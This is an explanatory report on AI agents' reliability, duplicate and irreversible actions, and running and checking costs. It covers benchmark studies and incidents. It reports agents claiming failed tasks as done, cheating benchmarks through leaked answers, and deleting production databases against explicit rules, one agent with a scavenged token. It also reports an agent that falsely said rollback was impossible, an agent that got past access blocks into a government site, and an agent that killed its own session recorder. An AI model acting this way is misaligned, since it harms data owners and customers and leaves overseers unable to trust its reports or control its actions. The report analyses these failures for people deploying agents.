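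GPT-5.5 did better on τ-bench, with a discrimination of 0.72, but the practical gain was small. Its Brier score was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.837 it would have scored by reporting its average success rate, 79.5%, after every task. Rabanser and colleagues also discarded each agent's least confident answers to see whether accuracy rose among the rest. On τ-bench, this worked no better than discarding answers at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 improved, and the gain was modest.

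Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* has similar results from office workflows. Toloka, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, found that models other than OpenAI's reported a task as done in 28% to 45% of the runs that had failed. OpenAI's models had a lower rate only because they rarely reported a task as done at all. An agent that cannot recognise its failures cannot pass difficult cases to a person, a safeguard many companies hope to rely on.

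### What two benchmarks cannot show

Neither benchmark tests long-horizon work or covers large software projects. The researchers cut off each GAIA task after ten minutes and each τ-bench task after five, so the study has no evidence on how reliability changes over hours or days. The Princeton group acknowledged this gap in Princeton's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), telling the US government that single-task evaluations miss the errors that accumulate over longer sessions.

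The samples are also small. The airline benchmark has 26 tasks, so each one changes the score by almost four percentage points. Each benchmark used one harness, and a better one might change the results. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the rewordings and judged the safety breaches, so the data include its mistakes. Where possible, the researchers used the least random output setting, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

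*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that rankings of agents depend on which tasks the tester picks, how hard they are and who judges them, so a higher-ranked agent may only be better suited to those tasks. The work also proposes measuring recoverability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. The Princeton metrics leave out recoverability, though it made a large difference in the runs Rahman and colleagues studied.

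Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* supports the main finding with a larger set of tasks. It describes 711 business workflows in which an agent passes only if the database ends in exactly the right state. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four points below GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra seven to nine points below, although Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent benchmarks. In the workflows that GPT-5.5 had handled reliably and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures came from an action nobody had requested or a wrong value written to the database. A company that upgraded because of the public scores would have made these workflows worse. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate, but its ranking of 17 other models closely matched the public one, so its tests are not simply unusual.

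### When a pass is not a usable result

A grader can check only what its designer thought to check. For example, automated tests for a bug fix show that the program behaves correctly in the tested cases, but not that the fix is readable, follows the project's conventions or leaves the rest of the program intact.

In 2026, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review agents' fixes for SWE-bench problems. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for the fact that maintainers also reject some good human work. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike most human contributors, could not revise their code after comments. The result is therefore limited evidence of what agents could achieve with a reviewer's help, but it shows that a SWE-bench score can be roughly twice the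 share of fixes that a project would accept as they stand.

An agent can also pass a benchmark by cheating. When Rabanser and colleagues audited their GAIA harness, they found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some agents had gone directly to websites hosting a copy of the benchmark. They closed these loopholes before publishing their final results. If a leaderboard's operators have not looked for such loopholes, its scores may reflect how well agents search for the answers.

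### The case that reliability is rising too

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they could be wrong, partly because slower progress in reliability may still be fast. A straight line through their reliability scores reaches 100% in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

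The best evidence for optimism comes from METR's time horizons. Better models complete longer tasks, but they also fail less often on tasks of the same length. Using METR's curve with a slope of 1, the expected failure rate on a one-hour task was:

| Model | Failure rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% |

The first and last of these models came out about a year apart. The last figure is uncertain because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is consistent with anything from 1.5% to 16%. Even so, a sixfold drop in that time seems like more than a small improvement.

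The curve also implies how quickly failure rates could fall tenfold, which Rabanser and colleagues consider hard to achieve. When a task is much shorter than the horizon, doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length would fall tenfold in about a year. Under the Weibull curve that Ord prefers, with k = 0.6, the same cut would take about 20 months. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% requires two such cuts, so it would take between two and a little over three years, even if each cut is as hard as the last.

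That projection could easily fail. It extends the curve into the range near 99%, where METR declines to publish a horizon, and it concerns well-defined tasks that a program can score. It also describes only how often agents fail, not how predictably. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that, at least for agents working alone where mistakes are serious, unpredictable failures stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that level. A much lower standard can be enough for a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reviews.

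In Toloka's tests, upgrading a model mostly fixed tasks that the old model had sometimes passed. The new model also failed 93% to 99% of the tasks that the old one had always failed. Such upgrades raise pass^k and leave failures that are easier to plan around, since an employer can run each kind of job several times and give the ones that always fail to a person. But comparing answers from repeated runs will not expose all the remaining errors, because the runs can agree on a wrong answer. On tasks that a GPT or Claude model sometimes passed, all its failed runs got the same field wrong in the same way about 74% of the time. The employer also has to repeat the trial with each new model, because GPT-5.6 failed at workflows that GPT-5.5 had handled reliably.

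## What happens when an agent does something that cannot be undone?

When an agent takes an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of some data, trying again no longer helps and can repeat the damage. An agent that takes such actions can succeed 99 times in 100 and still lose money overall if the one failure is expensive enough. In the two best-known cases of agents deleting company databases, the owners recovered their data, in one case from copies the agent could not reach.

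### Why a second attempt can make things worse

When an agent's actions can't be undone, retrying raises the chance of permanent loss as well as the chance of success. A programmer can discard an agent's failed code, but an agent that pays suppliers makes a real payment on each attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss, eight attempts have a 7.7% chance of causing at least one.

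Suppose an agent asks a bank to transfer money, and an ordinary network fault makes the request time out before a reply arrives. Either the request never reached the bank, or the bank made the transfer and the confirmation got lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases. If it repeats the request, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, it may not pay at all.

Software engineers' standard remedy is the idempotency key, a unique reference that a program attaches to its request. The bank carries out only one request per reference, so the program can safely repeat the request until it gets an answer, as long as it uses the same reference. A conventional program resends the stored request, but a language model writes each request afresh and may generate a new reference.

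### Restoring the agent leaves its effects in place

Many harnesses save copies of the agent's state, called checkpoints, during a run and restore one after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can double a payment. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference, makes the transfer, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of having paid, so it makes the transfer again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new transaction, and Bob receives a total of $1,000. Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

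In a test of this, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, ran the open model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The experiment was small and used only one model, but a better model would not obviously help, because the restored agent lacks the information it needs. Using the least random output setting does not reliably help either, because rounding differences on graphics chips can change the text between runs.

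A restore can also bring back a permission the agent has already used. In another of their tests, an agent used a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After a restore, the agent held the approval again, and an employee could direct it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the service kept a list of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) later tested five frameworks and supplies a fix for the software that saves and reloads checkpoints.

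The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" shows the same problem without any money involved. Restoring it to an earlier checkpoint would have cleared its false belief but left the account under the wrong name. None of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined changed a shared or outside system, so those runs cannot show how often errors remain after an agent is restored.

### How often agents repeat an action

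Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, measured duplicate actions in simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, social media posts, databases and software releases. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did jobs such as billing three customers or announcing a product, with instructions to do everything exactly once. The simulator disrupted chosen requests and recorded what actually happened, so Li did not have to rely on the agents' reports.

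| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service carried it out, confirmation lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Service carried it out but reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| Service carried it out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| Network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

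The frontier models handled a lost confirmation well because they checked the list of charges before retrying, found the charge and moved on. This check failed when the first request was still in progress. The agent found no charge and sent the request again, and then both charges went through. GPT-6 Astra did best on these delayed requests, with duplicates in 25% of episodes, while the other five frontier models ranged from 46% to 72%. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error, so it had no reason to check.

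Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the delayed case. Suppose the request never got through. The agent must eventually send it again to finish the job. Now suppose the request is slow and goes through after that point. Until then, every check gives the same answer as in the first case, so the agent sends the request again and the action happens twice. An agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest a request can take, waits that long and then checks. When Li drew the delays at random from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

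Idempotency keys worked much better. In the original setup, only the billing service and one social network accepted them. When Li changed every service to accept them, the agents attached keys in 98% of the disrupted episodes without further prompting, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, the mistake Zheng and colleagues' restored agents made every time. Li's agents mostly avoided it because they could still read their first request.

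Agents duplicated fewer actions on services that offered no way to check whether an action had happened (13%) than on services with a misleading check (28% to 31%). Without a check, frontier agents asked a simulated human operator, who knew the truth, in 87% of cases. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an employer who reads only the agent's report would rarely learn of the duplicate.

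Duplicates look far more common in *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in 2,880 pairs of trials on 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. In each pair, one trial ran normally and in the other the confirmation of an action was lost. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal trials. In the pairs where they did so, they completed only 46.7% of the disrupted trials correctly. When the harness repeated any request that returned an error, 53.3% of the trials produced a duplicate.

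The 53.3% reflects the automatic retrying more than the abilities of current models. The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the harness retried automatically. Li's frontier models faced the same fault and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when they could check for themselves. Automatic retries also did harm in Li's study, where they cut the share of episodes with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50% across four models, one of them from the weaker pair. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal and disrupted trials with two newer commercial models, so it is not confined to small ones. Their results also support Li's main finding. Every agent that could do the task also recovered on the three workflows whose services accepted keys, while blind retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials on five workflows with no protection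 against repeats.

Engineers call an action compensatable if a second action can make up for it, as a refund makes up for a double charge. No second action can recall a sent email. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer paid twice for a while.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. By SaaStr's account, he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had repeated it eleven times in capital letters. After database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually.

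The freeze was only text in the model's input, and no software enforced it. Lemkin had also assumed that his test version and his live app used different databases, but they shared one. Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live apps, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's documentation, every published app now has a production database separate from the one used while building. The agent's false statement about rollback could have done as much harm as the deletion, because an owner who believed it would have abandoned data that still existed.

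PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its rules forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them. The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. The call took nine seconds and deleted both the live data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

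The most recent backup that Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and he spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), citing a message from Crane, reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, after he wrote his account.

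In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. The company keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and concedes that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Crane had created his token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data.

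According to the AI Incident Database, on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of the Medicare statistics service, an Australian government website that reports on the country's public health insurance. The agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but deleted nothing. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

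The public learned of the breach three months later. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at how long OpenAI took to disclose it. Restoring a backup doesn't help here, because the files have already been read. Telling the owner quickly can still limit the harm, since the owner can then close the gap and find out what was taken, but the delay prevented that.

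All three agents met an obstacle (an empty query, a mismatched login, an access block) and took a drastic way around it that nobody had asked for. Three cases cannot show how often agents do this, since news outlets report failures and not uneventful runs. The explanations the Replit and PocketOS agents gave afterwards, which reporters called confessions, are weak evidence of why they acted as they did, because a model asked why it deleted a database will produce a plausible account whether or not it is true.

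### Harm inside successful runs

Benchmark runs give a less selective picture because researchers can read all of them. Rahman and colleagues checked their 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, including the runs that solved the task, and found 65. None of the 65 was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. Most destroyed files, data or databases, and many happened late in a long run, when the agent was clearing space to keep going.

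In one run, an agent building a software project got the message "No space left on device". It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and finished the build. The benchmark scored the run as solved, as it did another run in which an agent killed the process that was recording its own session.

A keyword search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The same command can clear a temporary folder or destroy a year's work, so judging its safety requires knowing what the folder contained. The count of 65 unsafe actions is approximate, because the two language models that judged the actions disagreed more about safety than about anything else. That is about one unsafe action in 39 runs, and one irreversible action in about 50. These were test environments, where agents may have had more freedom and their mistakes may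 have done less harm than in a company's systems.

### What a rare loss costs

Whether a small chance of disaster is worth taking depends on what the agent earns the rest of the time. Let V be the value of a successful run, p the success rate and c the cost of a run. Let q be the chance that a run causes a loss of size L. On average, a run pays if:

pV − c > qL

If a task is worth $100 and an agent succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of $10 per run, its expected gain is $90 − $10 = $80 per run before counting irreversible losses. If the possible loss is $1 million, the agent must cause it in fewer than one run in 12,500 (80/1,000,000) to come out ahead on average.

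An employer needs about 37,500 runs without a loss to be 95% confident that an agent's loss rate is below one in 12,500. If the true rate were one in 12,500, the chance of seeing no losses in n runs would be (1 − 1/12,500)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 37,500. A single loss raises the requirement to about 59,000 runs. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same, so a new model or a new kind of task weakens the evidence or restarts the count.

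Long tasks make the target harder to meet. If a run includes 20 actions that could each cause the loss, each must cause it no more than about once in 250,000 times. The rate Rahman and colleagues found, one irreversible action in 50 runs, would be tolerable at $80 a run only if the average loss stayed below about $4,100. A benchmark's rate will not carry over to a company's own work, but this one is so far from the target that the company's rate would have to be vastly lower to meet it.

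Raising the agent's success rate barely changes the tolerable rate of disaster. An agent that never failed would earn $90 a run instead of $80, which would move that rate only from one in 12,500 runs to one in 11,100. Reducing the loss has a much larger effect. If a working backup cut the loss from $1 million to $1,000 of time spent restoring files, the agent could cause one in every 12 runs and still break even, and about 36 runs without a loss would be enough evidence that it met that rate. Railway's 48-hour delay therefore protected its customers more than a more accurate agent could have.

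L is also hard to estimate because much of it may fall on other people. Crane's customers, the rental companies, had no say in whether PocketOS used an agent. An employer that counts only its own losses will accept a q that is too high.

### People delete databases too

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). In 2024, Google Cloud removed the data of an Australian fund that had $124 billion in assets. No AI agent was involved, and a backup at another company saved the fund, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

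In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that such cases are failures of tools, not of agents, which have only exposed existing weaknesses. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools, but the fixes largely support him. Replit separated its databases and Railway delayed its deletions, and both are old remedies that would also have protected a careless person. The same reasoning applies to permissions and approvals.

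The reply is less convincing on how often those weaknesses are exposed. Abdelwahab writes that agents act faster than people, take more steps and may drift from what the user asked. He adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on. Railway has an interest in emphasizing the agent's role, but most agents in Rahman and colleagues' runs did keep acting after their first mistake, which supports his point. A person fixing a login in a test environment might also delete the wrong volume, but would be less likely to search unrelated files for a token beforehand.

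The expected-loss formula can be used to choose between an agent and a person if the numbers are available. A person doing the same job might also cause the loss, so only the difference in risk matters. If an agent saves $30 a task and the loss is $1 million, the agent is worth using as long as it adds less than one disaster in about 33,000 tasks. If it causes fewer disasters than people do, it is worth using even when it saves nothing.

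None of these studies measured how often people make irreversible mistakes. Li, Sah and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues gave their tasks only to agents, and the incident reports include the number of disasters but not the number of tasks. The closest comparison comes from the software company that He and colleagues followed, where the share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise as AI use spread. But mistakes that developers can reverse don't need a formula for rare losses.

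## What does it cost to run an agent and check its work?

Running an agent is often cheap compared with paying a person to do the same task, but checking its work can cost many times more than the run. Running costs grow faster than the number of steps because the model rereads the whole history at every step. Analysts disagree about whether the best agents are becoming more expensive relative to people, but the stronger evidence suggests they are not. Even so, several large companies overspent on AI in 2026 and began limiting its use.

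### Rereading the history

A language model remembers nothing between calls, so at each step the harness sends it everything again: the instructions, every earlier action and every result. AI companies charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). If each step adds d tokens to the history, a run of n steps reads:

tokens read = d × (1 + 2 + … + n) = d × n(n + 1)/2

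If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each step and rereads the whole history every time, it reads about 10 million tokens over 100 steps and about 40 million over 200, so doubling the length of the run quadruples the reading. The 200-step run produces 400,000 tokens of history, and the model reads each of them about 100 times on average.

TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* (August 2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input would cost about $100 for 100 steps and $400 for 200 steps, before any discount. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, the output would cost only $2.50 and $5, respectively.

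Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 software repairs four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they examined most closely, rereading earlier text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though the provider charged a much lower price for it.

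### What caching saves

That lower price comes from prompt caching. Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole input and produces intermediate results. A provider can store these and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. This suits agents well because each request consists of the previous one plus a little more text.

If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, the reading costs about $12 instead of $100 in the 100-step run, and about $44 instead of $400 in the 200-step run. Doubling the number of steps still nearly quadruples the reading cost.

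*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar et al., 2026) tested caching in more than 500 web research sessions. Caching cut costs by nearly 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 41% to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Most of the savings came from the 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions at the start of each session, so an agent with shorter instructions might save less.

Small mistakes can eliminate the savings from caching. If a developer puts the current time at the top of the instructions, every request starts differently and the provider cannot reuse anything. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) reports a long run that cost $2.03 without caching, about $0.37 with it, and $2.06 when the developers marked the wrong place for the cache to begin. The cheapest version, in which the agent reread its full history, succeeded in 74% of runs. An agent that worked from a regularly refreshed selection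 cost $0.66 and succeeded every time, though the samples were small.

### What summarising loses

A long run can outgrow the model's context window, so most harnesses have the model summarise its work, then delete the history and let it continue from the summary. This process, called compaction, also saves money. If the harness in the earlier example compacts every 50 steps, the 200-step run reads about 10 million tokens instead of 40 million, not counting the summaries. With regular compaction, cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. However, the provider cannot reuse its cache of the deleted text, which offsets part of the saving.

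Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how summarising the history affects agents that reproduce research papers, rebuild software and train small models. They varied how long the history could get before the harness summarised it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read a million tokens at once. GPT-5.3-Codex, which can read 400,000, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers when the harness summarised earliest and about 0.60 when it waited until 260,000 tokens or more. The researchers also tried four alternatives to the standard method, including saving the full history to a file, and none did consistently better.

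An agent's score can stay the same even as summaries of its history drop instructions. In the software-rebuilding task, the instructions told the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. The agent could recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the deleted history. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

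The score measurements come from two runs per task and setting, and a language model judged which rules were missing. The pattern still matters for irreversible actions, because "do not delete anything without asking" is the kind of instruction that a project's files don't contain.

A summary can also create false certainty by mixing an agent's plans with facts that tools confirmed, so that the agent can no longer tell them apart. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined the summarising instructions of 29 agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps as well as facts. A line such as "restock the machine on Thursday" may depend on a delivery that never arrived. The paper proposes having a second model compare each entry with the original tool results and remove entries that contain only plans or interpretations.

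### The same task, a different bill

Agents take a different route each time, so the same task can cost very different amounts. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each problem. The most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as much in the most extreme case. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off, and agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files more often in the expensive runs. Models also used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved, which suggests that they often cannot tell when to give up.

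In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a newer model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five software tasks. Costs for identical runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 above or below the average. With that much variation, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which nearly agrees with the finding of a twofold difference.

The studies disagree on which tokens cost the most. In Smékal's runs, the provider could reuse 96% of the input, and output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Shortening the history would have saved little, while finishing in fewer steps would have saved more. Smékal notes that the split depends on a provider's prices and how much input it can reuse, so a company has to measure its own.

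Replacing a full specification with a short description of what the user wanted also raised costs, by about 30% on average and by 115% on one task. It had no clear effect on how often the agent succeeded, perhaps because four of the five tasks were so easy that the agent solved them at least 98% of the time.

Agents predict their own token use badly. Bai and colleagues asked each model to estimate its token use before starting. The estimates were almost always too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Forecasts based on measured use work better. In Smékal's study, a simple formula predicted the cost of other versions of a task with a typical error of 36% after one 11-cent trial run, compared with 161% without the trial. *TokenCast* (2026) updates its forecast while the agent works. In replays of recorded runs, using these forecasts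 to control budgets saved 21% of the tokens without reducing the number of runs completed.

### Are frontier agents getting more expensive?

METR's time horizons would be less impressive if each increase came from spending much more on every task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examined this using a METR chart of how each model's 50% horizon rises with the budget allowed per task. Ord divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost. For example, a model that needs $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour. Horizons are measured in the time a person would need, so he could compare this cost with an engineer's pay of about $120 an hour.

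Each model has a budget at which its hourly cost is lowest, which Ord called the sweet spot. Costs there ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond that budget, each extra dollar adds less to the model's horizon. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the point where its horizon stopped growing much, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case affordable agents would fall further behind METR's trend over time.

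He acknowledged several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, he compared cost with horizon rather than with release date, and METR had apparently estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from the prices of o1, an older model.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that higher agent costs make progress unsustainable only if they rise as a share of what a person would cost for the same work. A longer task needs more tokens, just as it needs more hours from a person.

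A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong measured that share using METR's records of individual runs. For each model, the analyst took successful runs on tasks close to its 50% horizon, estimated the cost of each from the tokens used, and divided it by METR's estimate of what a person would cost. Recent frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend as horizons grew. When the analyst counted a run as successful only if it cost less than 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with unlimited spending.

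The two methods give different hourly costs because they start from different amounts. Ord's budget is the most that the agent may spend on any task in the test, including tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. Successes on those long tasks raise the horizon, so the agent needs a budget large enough to pay for them to reach its longest horizon. Ord then divides that budget by the shorter horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon in that range. The LessWrong analyst calculated that this method overstates typical hourly costs by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model, which is enough variation to create a false trend. The upward slope also relied heavily on o3 and GPT-5, the models with the doubtful prices.

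The LessWrong figure is closer to what an employer would pay for work at a model's horizon, and it draws on more models. It is also biased, because successful runs tend to be cheaper. But even if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, an agent that succeeds half the time would cost about 6% of the human price instead of 3%, which would not change the conclusion.

Ord commented on a draft of the analysis but does not appear to have published a direct reply. In earlier answers to readers, he accepted that a subset of METR's data was enough to raise the question but not to settle it. Responding to another writer's cost model, he also suggested that the cost of human checking might make long tasks uneconomic before the price of AI does.

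Neither method covers work where the agent has to keep finding improvements. METR (2026) tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about $2,500 of human labour. METR then measured the budget above which a person would achieve more than an agent for the same money. After more than $10,000 of agent spending, METR put this budget at between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. Most of the money went on experiments rather than tokens. METR thinks its harness was wasteful, but expects that a cheaper one would not change this budget dramatically.

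### Cost per completed task

A run that fails still costs money, and somebody has to find out that it failed. If a check always catches failures and the agent tries again until it succeeds, then:

cost per completed task = (run cost + checking cost) / success rate

An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average to complete a task. If each run costs $5 and each check costs $50, a completed task costs $55 / 0.5 = $110, of which $100 is checking. Making the model free would save only $10. Raising the success rate to 90% would cut the total to about $61, and replacing the human check with an automated test that costs almost nothing would cut it to about $10. Such tests are a large part of why agents spread first in programming.

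Without the checking cost, the formula is a published measure called cost-of-pass, which METR (2026) describes in a review of ways to measure agents' ability. The review also covers the measure used for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. That measure adds the cost of expert review and of redoing failed work by hand.

The need to check an agent's work also limits the length of tasks worth giving it. Suppose checking the work takes a fifth as long as doing it. Even if the agent runs for free, it must succeed more than one time in five, or the checking will cost more than hiring someone to do the whole job. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so an agent is much harder to justify for a long report that takes an expert a day to verify than for a bug fix with good tests.

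The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, but an agent fails some tasks however many times it tries. An employer can avoid endless retries by trying the agent once and giving failures to a person. The agent is then worth trying if the run and the check together cost less than the success rate times the person's price. In the example, the agent saves money only on tasks for which a person would charge more than $110.

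A failure that the check misses adds whatever harm the wrong result does. Let m be the chance that a run fails and passes the check anyway, and L the average loss when that happens. Then:

cost per good result = (run cost + checking cost + m × L) / success rate

If the $50 check catches four failures in five, m is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With a loss of $1,000, each good result costs ($55 + $100) / 0.5 = $310. Out of 100 runs costing $5,500 in total, the check would accept 60, so the employer would appear to pay about $92 for each good result. But ten of the 60 would be wrong, and because the check missed them, the agent would look cheaper than it is until the losses arrive.

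A quicker check can still be better when missed failures cost little. Suppose a quick $10 check catches only half the failures. If a missed failure costs $100, a good result costs $80 with the quick check and $130 with the careful one. If a missed failure costs $1,000, a good result costs $530 with the quick check and $310 with the careful one.

### Budgets in 2026

*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for the year, largely through Anthropic's Claude Code. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). In June, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta and AT&T had also introduced limits. Amazon scrapped a leaderboard that ranked employees by how many tokens they used, which rewarded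 spending rather than results.

In October, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported on an internal memo from the consulting firm, where some staff had been spending up to $1,000 a month. Under the memo, staff who needed more had to get approval to charge it to a project. Accenture disputed the report, and *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) quotes its statement that it had set no firm limit and that the $29 illustrated one part of its funding.

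Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, ran up the $1,000 bill over a weekend. Jenkins called the sum "pretty annoying" rather than serious, but a company with hundreds of agents could lose a lot of money in the same way.

Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that his team's computing cost far more than its staff. His team does deep-learning research, which needs expensive computing with or without agents, so the remark is weak evidence about what agents cost. The caps also don't prove that agents cost more than people. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled contributors, Uber's limit equals ten hours of an engineer's time a month. An agent that saves more time than that pays for itself even at the cap. Bills can also rise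 while each task gets cheaper, because people run many more tasks.

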